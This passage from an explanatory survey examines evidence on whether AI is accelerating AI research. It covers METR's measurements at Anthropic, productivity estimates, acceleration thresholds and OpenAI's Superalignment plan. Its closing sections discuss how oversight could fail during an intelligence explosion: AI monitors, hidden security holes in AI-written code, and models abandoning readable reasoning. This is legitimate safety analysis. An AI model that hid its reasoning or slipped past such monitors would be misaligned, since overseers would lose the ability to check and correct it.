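Some evidence already suggests that repeated work by the same model adds little. *Does AI speed up research?* reports that in March 2026 AI agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of skilled human labour, but running an agent twice did not yield two weeks' worth. The article compares the agent to a robot that can reach only the low apples on a tree. This is a good reason to doubt estimates that simply count copies of a model. It is weaker evidence about a loop in which models improve, since a better model could find improvements that the earlier one could not.

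Nobody has measured how far AI research can run in parallel. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. The period needs to be fixed because researchers who work for longer also face harder problems, and the resulting slowdown could be mistaken for a failure to work together.

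### The limit set by work that AI cannot do

Suppose that AI speeds up most research tasks *s* times but leaves a share *h* of the work as slow as before. A project that used to take a year then takes *h* + (1 − *h*)/*s* years, so

speed-up = 1 ÷ [*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*].

However large *s* becomes, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/*h*. If *h* is 10%, making the other 90% of the work ten times as fast makes the whole project 5.3 times as fast. Making it a hundred times as fast gives 9.2, and a thousand times gives 9.9. Even if that 90% took no time at all, the project would be only 10 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, and it explains why AI could write nearly all of a company's code without transforming its rate of progress.

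The limit is less strict if more of one kind of work can partly replace another. For example, a company might run many extra experiments instead of asking an expert which one is most promising. In the model Tadepalli uses, a company moves all its staff to the work AI cannot do. If no task can make up for another, research effort can rise at most 1/*h* times, as before, which is 10-fold when *h* is 10%. With Tadepalli's baseline value for how well tasks can replace each other, the same *h* allows a rise of about 370-fold, though this number is very uncertain.

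The most important reply is that *h* will not stay at 10%. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. In its model of the whole economy, advances in one field help others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. Ord's result is a reason not to take the infinity literally, but the point about bottlenecks doesn't depend on growth becoming infinite.

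Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate how fast *h* is falling. The time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Tadepalli combines its growth with the spread of lengths among 96 of METR's tasks. If the tasks in AI research have a similar spread of lengths, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Starting from 10%, three doublings would reduce *h* to 4%, then 1.6%, then 0.7%, and raise the strict limit from 10 to about 25, 60 and 150.

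The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, so three doublings would take 13 months. Less than half of that growth came from better software and the rest came from more compute, so with a fixed stock of chips and the same pace of software progress, three doublings would take a little over two years. In Tadepalli's simulations, automation advanced fast enough for an explosion in 85% of cases, while efficiency improved fast enough in 56%.

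Tadepalli's estimate of *h* assumes that tasks are harder the longer they take people. But some of the hardest tasks in research are short. An experienced scientist may need only a minute to see that a result is suspicious or that a project is not worth continuing. If AI learns to do longer and longer projects but remains poor at these judgements, *h* will fall much more slowly than the time horizon suggests.

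### Lambert and Greenblatt on research judgement

An exchange in 2025 centred on how soon AI will acquire such judgement. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open language model Tülu 3, criticised *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI research becomes up to a hundred times as fast within a few years. He argued that much of machine learning cannot be solved by fast trial and error. Researchers look through data, develop intuitions and sometimes start a large training run on a hunch. His team, for instance, found by luck that a small dataset for teaching a model to follow instructions also made it better at mathematics.

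Lambert also warned against reading too much into benchmark scores. Companies treat popular tests as training goals and pay for new data that closely resembles the questions, so scores can rise steeply without a general jump in ability. He doubted that companies short of compute would give billions of dollars' worth of it to AI researchers. He expected a lot of progress, but no obvious acceleration.

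Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that *AI 2027* already allows for much of this. In the forecast, AI that fully automates research engineering speeds up AI R&D only about fivefold, and Greenblatt expected about threefold. A 25-fold speed-up comes only when AI matches the best researchers at everything, including the messy parts of the work. The forecast assumes that people working without AI's help would need about five years to get from the first kind of AI to the second.

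Greenblatt thought three to ten years of unassisted human work was more likely than thirty. The field had gone from AlexNet, an early success of deep learning in image recognition, to GPT-4 in about a decade, though with a huge increase in compute. He also suggested that developers could teach a model judgement by rewarding it when its research idea improves a small training run, or by having it predict the results of experiments. The price of running a model of a given ability was falling 9- to 40-fold a year, so AI researchers who greatly sped up that decline would pay for themselves. But he conceded that companies' decision not to spend all their compute on research was some evidence that the returns were limited.

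Lambert replied that most of the disagreement came from the first step, the fivefold speed-up from automated engineering, which he did not believe. He thought that compute, not ability, made research faster, and that the current gains did not necessarily improve models' scientific reasoning or intuition.

METR's measurements do not settle the disagreement. The time horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025 but every 131 days from 2023 onward, which looks like the acceleration Lambert did not expect. But much of the growth came from more compute, which fits his view of what makes research faster. Success on longer tasks also does not directly test research judgement. Greenblatt's proposals for training that judgement remain plausible and would be easiest to try on small experiments with a clear result.

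### Why help with one component gives only a spurt

AI will probably speed up some parts of model development more than others. This can produce an acceleration that soon ends, even though the early data might look just like the start of an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model that needs two processes, where the total compute is the sum of what each uses. Suppose that each uses half of the total, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total compute from 1 to 0.55, so overall efficiency is 1.8 times as high. Another tenfold improvement reduces the total to 0.505, a further gain of only 9%. The overall gain cannot exceed twofold unless AI also improves the other process.

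A spurt can also end because a component is close to its limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels now use 50% of a chip's capacity, perfect kernels would only double the speed. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may have much further to go.

The fastest gains should come where AI can check its own work with little time and compute. Testing whether a change makes a finished model run faster is quick, but finding out whether a new architecture is better can require training large models. Running costs could therefore fall dramatically while the design of new models advanced at nearly its old pace. To distinguish a spurt from a lasting acceleration, a company would need to report which components AI is improving, not just the total gain.

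### AI research skill and broader ability

The loop might also keep accelerating without making AI much better at other tasks. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Better algorithms improve both, but only the narrow capabilities feed back into the loop.

Suppose that every doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes efficiency grow 20% faster. The growth rate of broad ability is efficiency's growth rate multiplied by how strongly broad ability responds to more efficient algorithms. If the response weakens by 10% with each doubling, broad ability still accelerates, since 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08. If the response halves each time, broad ability's growth slows by 40% with each doubling, since 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, even as AI research accelerates. This could happen if companies lacked the data to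 teach skills other than AI research. Cunningham and colleagues regard the sharp division between AI research and other skills as a simplification. An acceleration would probably extend to other work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, and progress there might eventually improve other skills.

The usual measures of progress could hide such a gap. Ord points out that a model could in theory reach an infinite time horizon just by becoming perfectly reliable at the kinds of task tested. It might still be worse than a person at learning on the job or having original ideas.

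*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that a large gap is likely. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Reed thinks that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that for most jobs the practice material does not exist. The internet is full of programs, but for most other work it contains only descriptions and advice. A model can write persuasively about how to win a board game and still play it badly. Being able to learn from fewer examples would not help where there are none.

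Reed also doubts that AI researchers could make up for this with simulations. To simulate a market, for example, they would need to know what people will want, which nobody knows until people choose. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass the automatic grading on SWE-bench, a test based on real software repairs. An isolated AI company's models could therefore score ever higher without getting much better at most work. Reed concludes that AI will have to learn other skills through use in the real world, which takes time.

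Reed's argument is strongest for skills that depend on other people's reactions, such as running a company or winning an election. It is weaker for an AI that is very good at learning, which could pick up these skills after its release. Reed answers that developers could not tell a good learning method from a bad one without varied real problems to test it on. But developers could leave whole subjects out of a model's training and then measure how quickly it learns them. And as Greenblatt replied to Lambert, problems that would take people a long time might not delay AIs that are far better at research than any person.

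A narrow explosion would reduce some dangers, since AI that excelled only at improving algorithms could do less in the outside world. But alignment research could be among the fields that fall behind, because its results are harder to check than efficiency gains.

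## 2025 and 2026: measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Most estimates of an intelligence explosion relied on guesses about how much AI helps the people who build it. Since 2025 several groups have tried to measure this, and their results range from a slowdown to a 12-fold speedup. The groups often measured different things. AI might let engineers write code ten times as fast, but they also plan, read and discuss, so each might get only three times as much done. Their experiments still need chips, so their company's algorithms might improve less than twice as fast. The speedup in its models' overall progress might be smaller still, because part of that progress comes from larger training runs, and faster coding doesn't make those runs larger.

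### Developers who felt faster but were slower

In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly allowing or forbidding AI use on each of 246 tasks. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The trial covered a small group of developers using the models of early 2025, and some had little practice with AI tools, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI companies in late 2026. The developers' mistaken beliefs matter more, because much of the later evidence consists of employees' estimates of their own productivity, and these developers were wrong even about the direction of the effect.

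METR then began a larger trial with about 40 developers, described in its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025). New data in its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) suggested that more recent models do speed developers up. But the method had become unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they did not submit tasks that they might have had to do without it. If AI helped most with those tasks, the trial would understate the benefit.

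In 2025, few people expected a large acceleration. That August, METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked about growth in "effective compute". This growth is the factor by which a team would have had to increase its compute to match a newer model while still using the older model's algorithms. If a company doubles its training compute and its algorithms become twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold. The median expert gave a 20% chance that this growth would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave 8%.

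### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Another approach is to study the models that researchers produce rather than the researchers themselves. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures of progress: METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and an index based on WeirdML. The ECI merges many benchmarks into one score, and WeirdML is a programming test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools.

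Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early part of each record, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date, and checked how well each one predicted the next six months. It found strong evidence that progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML. A pair of straight lines described the data best, with one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

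This looks more like the effect of a new training method than of AI speeding up research. Around the time reasoning models appeared, companies began using much more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer. The three measures that accelerated also consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. But several curves that keep bending upwards fitted the data almost as well as the two lines, so the test can't rule out a feedback loop.

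### Anthropic's fourfold estimate

In the same month, Anthropic published a system card describing the abilities and risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview. Technical staff reported that AI made them roughly four times as productive, but Anthropic judged that AI was far from doubling the company's overall pace of progress, and that the gains were mainly in engineering rather than research judgement. Both can be true because individual productivity is only one influence on that pace.

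In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explained that a literal fourfold gain would make Anthropic indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without them. Redwood considered that very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before the Mythos announcement, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. In a METR survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

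In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered not very informative because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also objected that the argument did not account for the possibility that research could accelerate substantially well before AI could do all of it.

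Tests of the models themselves gave mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but solved few complex debugging problems. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its own researchers, Mythos Preview did better in 64% of cases, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This is some evidence that the models' judgement is improving, though choosing the next step in an existing project is easier than choosing the project.

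### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote 80% of its merged code, and that the average contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. A month later, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what this increase implied for research. He stressed that the conclusions were his own and that some colleagues disagreed.

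Suppose that a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, such as thinking, writing and running experiments. If people used to spend half their time on each and AI helps only with the code, a standard economic formula gives

output = code<sup>0.5</sup> × other work<sup>0.5</sup> = 8<sup>0.5</sup> × 1 ≈ 2.8.

The researcher gets 2.8 times as much done. Kwa found that this result changes surprisingly little if code and other work are better or worse substitutes than the formula assumes. If they are poor substitutes, people would stop writing code once they had enough, so they would write eight times as much only if coding became enormously faster, which would free most of their time for other work. If they are good substitutes, people would spend nearly all their time coding and could produce eight times the code with a much smaller gain in speed. If research needed code and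 other work in fixed proportions, the eightfold increase could not have happened, because however fast coding became, people would have at most twice the time for other work, and so could use at most twice the code.

The weak point is the assumption that a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as a line in 2023. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, with a rough central estimate of 1.83. People also use AI to write things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as extra charts or tests. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value.

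The table applies Kwa's formula to each case. The last column converts a researcher's output into the pace of research as a whole by raising it to the power 0.55. The exponent, which Kwa takes from Ryan Greenblatt, is below 1 because compute for experiments does not increase with the researcher's output.

| Assumption about the new code | Increase in useful code | Researcher's output | Pace of research |
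|---|---|---|---|
| Every line is as useful as before | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 1.83 times as many lines for the same work | 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 1.5 times as many lines, half of little value | 2.7 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

Kwa's own central estimate was that a researcher's output had increased about 2.5 times. He did not think wordier code could explain most of the increase in code per person, which rose from 2.5 times its old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to 8, because AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that rise. His argument is fair, but it doesn't address how useful the extra code was. As code becomes easier to produce, people ask for code that is less valuable. Some of the increase may also have gone into products rather than research. The figures do show that a large change was under way, and they are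 hard to reconcile with a fourfold increase in everyone's productivity.

### The 15% threshold

For the loop to keep accelerating by itself, a better model has to raise research output by enough to produce a still larger improvement in the next one. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much is enough. They call the result self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even if compute and human staff stop growing. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

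return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1.

The return to research is much like *r* in the earlier growth models. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is 1. The last number is about 6.5. It comes from the past relation between training compute and ECI scores, with efficiency measured on a natural logarithmic scale, so that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds 6.5 × ln 2 ≈ 4.5 points. The gain in research effort per point must therefore exceed

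1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15,

or about 15%.

With a return of 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles, or progress slows. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15%, because 4.5 successive gains of that size roughly double it. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

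For the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues used Anthropic's fourfold estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster, and Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. Spreading a fourfold gain evenly over 16 points gives

4<sup>1/16</sup> ≈ 1.09,

or 9% per point. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency raises research effort by a little under half, and the loop fades. They expect the gain per point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

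Both the 9% and the 15% could easily be wrong. The 9% is probably too high as an average, because the fourfold figure is self-reported and staff are only one input to research. If research effort only doubled over those 16 points, the gain was about 4% per point. But the 15% may also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress from 3-fold to 10-fold a year. At 10-fold, with research effort still tripling, the return would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%. They also note that research effort may now be growing much faster than the historical rate they used. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calibration shows what a company would need to measure, but the gap between 9% and 15% is too small to be reassuring.

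### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, is the most detailed measurement so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI from 12 August to 29 October. They also interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR needed mostly to analyse the data.

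METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised by a speedup factor near 1.3 or 3. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the team was not unanimous.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. In METR's main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

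The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. It accounts for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models or how the index combines tests. Putting easy and hard benchmarks on one scale requires an assumption about how difficulty is distributed among them. Under other reasonable assumptions, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

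The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its later progress look faster than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. Only the first explanation would weaken the finding. A slow period at Anthropic before October 2025 could also exaggerate the change.

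Unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The internal models released to staff since then are hard to reconcile with that view. METR dated each of them by the day most employees could use it. It did not test these models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's scores.

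### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A faster pace could have other causes, such as more chips, more staff or a lucky discovery. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but by October 2026 it thought AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled and that share is right, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

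The 80% is a judgement rather than a calculation, and Anthropic's staff disagreed. Brinsa reports that one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and its 2025 trial supports that caution.

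So far, AI has contributed mainly by helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers described "signs of life". This fits OpenAI's figures, in which people still did nearly all the high-level planning.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) stresses METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck over the next year. Readers can't assess that finding because Anthropic removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks from the published version.

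### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information. METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, who oversees its safety policy, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

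METR kept control of its conclusions and could tell readers where a redaction mattered. But it acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. Partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. That check might have been as useful as the speed estimate to anyone worried about alignment falling behind.

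Some acceleration is likely and a doubling is plausible on the public evidence alone. Readers have to trust METR's judgement for anything beyond that, especially how much of the acceleration AI caused. That judgement is more credible because METR has criticised Anthropic's reasoning before, but outsiders can't check it.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy treats a large acceleration as a warning sign. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold requires the company to observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI's contribution as a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

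Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code in its products and that AI made research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version, which METR read, was less definite. It gave a central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

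METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said Anthropic might already have crossed its early-warning threshold by then. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates, so a policy that depends on whether a company has passed exactly 2 leaves much to the company's discretion.

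Anthropic's position changed quickly after that. By September the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz. In early November Anthropic told prospective investors, in the filing for its share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The declaration is therefore partly a forecast, and does not confirm that AI had already doubled the pace.

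### From a doubled pace to a tenfold gain in labour

Cotra argued that a doubling of overall progress is a bigger change than it sounds, because it requires a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. Suppose that each contributes half, and that compute keeps growing as before. To double the total, algorithms must improve three times as fast:

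½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2.

If algorithms contribute two-thirds of progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so speeding up progress by 2 to 3 times takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required gain keeps growing. Cotra's rough estimate for October 2026 was 10 times, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. She noted that this was close to the staff's own figure of 12.

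The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Cotra's figure assumes the doubling it is supposed to help explain, and the staff's figure comes from an informal poll. If the true acceleration were 1.4 and algorithms contributed half of progress, algorithms would have to improve 1.8 times as fast. The same squaring would then give a labour gain of only 3.2, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. METR's range of estimates is compatible with either a moderate or a very large change in how researchers work.

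Cotra also described the simplest projection, in which better AI speeds up researchers, who then build better AI sooner, and the acceleration compounds, leading to superintelligence within a year. She called it naive. It holds only if the recent trend continues through every obstacle to the feedback loop, including scarce compute, harder ideas and tasks that AI cannot yet do. One year of faster progress provides little information about these obstacles.

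### How forecasts changed

The assessment surprised many people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz was less surprised because he thought the companies' statements had pointed to this for months. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on automation. If that trend continued, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had estimated a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

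On 10 November the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of the update's forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. Previously, the forecaster who expected it soonest had given a 50% chance of its arrival before 2029. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Nextgov/FCW reported that month that Sentinel, another forecasting group, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

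These forecasts should not count as separate confirmation of an acceleration, because the AI Futures Project's main new evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. If that estimate is too high, the forecasts that rely on it will have to shift to later dates.

Researchers' opinions may also have shifted, but the best interview study is too old to show it. Field and colleagues published their interviews in March 2026 but conducted them before the faster pace began, so the scepticism they found in universities is a poor guide to how academics see the newer evidence.

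### Why a doubled pace is not yet self-sustaining

Suppose a company adopts an AI tool that doubles its research effort once and never improves. Suppose also that λ and β both equal 1 in the growth equation and that, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, research effort and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year. The company's algorithms at first improve twice as fast as before. But it soon uses up the easier ideas, and the speedup falls to 1.4 times after six months, 1.2 after a year and 1.06 after two. The algorithms stay ahead of where they would have been without the tool, but their growth returns to the old rate.

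A doubled pace that lasts for a year, as METR's main estimate suggests, is therefore a sign that AI's contribution kept increasing. A feedback loop would explain this, but Anthropic could also have kept buying chips, hiring people and learning to use its tools. METR ruled out *faster* growth in training compute, but not ordinary growth, which would by itself have made each model better at helping with research. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if the pace keeps rising when these inputs stop growing, and no leading company has stopped adding them.

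An intelligence explosion would also require the pace to keep rising, and METR compared only the rates before and after October 2025. If the new rate continues, Anthropic will make two years of progress, at the old rate, every year. With a self-sustaining loop, the speedup would grow from 2 times to perhaps 3 and then 5 without any new chips or staff.

Cotra's tenfold estimate does not clearly pass the 15% test either. If labour and compute matter equally, ten times the labour raises research effort about 3.2 times. The best internal model of October 2026 was presumably at least 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the average gain would be no more than about 7% per point. That is about half the central threshold, though roughly equal to the lower one implied by faster algorithmic progress. The recent gain per point could also be much larger than the average since early 2025. And because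 the measurements cover mostly well-specified tasks, the loop might pass the test for narrow capabilities long before it does for broad ones.

A company could measure more directly how much extra capability adds to productivity by running a randomised trial, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. Anthropic, for example, might give some research teams a model five points stronger than the other teams' model and leave chips and staff unchanged. If each point raises productivity by 9%, the teams with the stronger model should get about one and a half times as much research done as the others. If each point raises it by 15%, they should get about twice as much done.

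## 2023 to 2026: the plan to have AI do alignment research

If AI can speed up research on AI capabilities, it might also speed up research on AI safety. Solomonoff had hoped in 1985 that machines would help people keep up with new technology, and Christiano later hoped that weaker AI systems would help align stronger ones. In July 2023 OpenAI started a research programme based on this idea and set a deadline for it.

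### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set out a plan to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI would then run it on vast amounts of compute and use it to align more capable systems step by step, up to superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, led the new team with Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They had four years to solve the core technical problems, and OpenAI committed 20% of the compute it had already secured to the effort.

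To align the first automated researcher, OpenAI planned to have AI systems help people judge work that they could not judge alone, an approach called scalable oversight. It would also study generalisation, meaning how a model trained on tasks that people can check behaves on tasks that they can't. It would use software to search for bad behaviour and for signs of it inside the model. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them.

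The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 members. According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune report based on about six anonymous sources, the team never received anything close to 20%, and executives routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. One source said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the last year. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions.

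OpenAI had promised the compute to alignment research and expected several teams to contribute, so the Superalignment team's share does not show exactly how far the company fell short. The team also ended before it could find out whether AI can do alignment research. But its end is evidence that a company may not give alignment the resources it promised, even after calling the work vital.

### Aschenbrenner's plan for an explosion

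In the "Superalignment" chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the team, described how the plan might work during an intelligence explosion. He considers the possibility that AI could go from roughly human level to vastly superhuman in less than a year. The usual way of aligning language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback, would then fail. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the highly rated ones. But if an AI system wrote a million lines of code in a programming language it had invented, no human rater could tell whether the code contained a hidden security hole.

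In the first stage of Aschenbrenner's plan, researchers use improved versions of existing methods to align systems that are somewhat more capable than people. He thought this was feasible, partly because judging work is easier than producing it. He might need months or years to write a paper, but only a couple of hours to tell whether someone else's was any good. An AI critic could also point a human reviewer to one suspicious line among a million. Good behaviour also often carries over to new settings, as when models trained on feedback in English behave well in French too. In the second stage, millions of these aligned systems do the research needed to align their far more capable successors.

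He wanted companies to be willing to give a large fraction of their compute to this work, and to have extremely high confidence in their methods before each major step up in capability. Even if each step had an independent 95% chance of success, ten in a row would succeed only about 60% of the time. He also wanted defences in case alignment failed, such as isolated computers and AI monitors that might need as much compute as the systems they watched.

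Aschenbrenner was optimistic about the technical problem but much less optimistic about solving it during an intelligence explosion. Automated AI researchers might redesign AI so thoroughly that methods tested at the start would no longer work. For example, current models write out much of their reasoning in words, which helps people catch bad intentions, and he expected more efficient designs to abandon this. People would also have to trust claims about alignment from systems whose own alignment was uncertain. He asked whether automated alignment research, which lacks trustworthy measures of progress, could keep up with automated capabilities research under the pressure of an international race.

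### Two feedback loops at different speeds

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith put this question in terms of two feedback loops in *AI for AI safety* (2025). The capabilities loop is recursive self-improvement. In the safety loop, people get better at handling more capable AI systems by using ones that are already safe enough. If capabilities research uses fast AI labour while safety research depends on a few people, those people will probably run out of time.

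The safety loop could fall far behind even if AI helped with much of the work. Suppose that capabilities research runs ten times faster, but only half of alignment work does, while the other half takes as long as before. Alignment research then speeds up by

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/10) = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8 times.

In one year, capabilities would make ten years' worth of progress at the old pace, and alignment less than two. The 1/*h* limit on alignment's speedup applies to any partly automated project.

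An obvious remedy is to give alignment more compute. The table shows how much that and other changes would help.

| Share of alignment work that AI speeds up | Speed-up of that share | Speed-up of the rest | Alignment research as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 times | None | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 100 times | None | 2.0 times |
| 50% | 10 times | 2 times | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 10 times | None | 5.3 times |

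Giving automated researchers more compute helps little as long as half of the work still needs people. Doubling the speed of the human half would help much more, but would probably take more than twice the staff, because researchers get in each other's way. Extra compute helps a lot only when AI can do nearly all of the work.

The comparison assumes that alignment has to make as many years' worth of progress as capabilities do. That could be too strict, since some methods might work on the next generation of models with little change, or too lenient, if superhuman systems bring entirely new problems.

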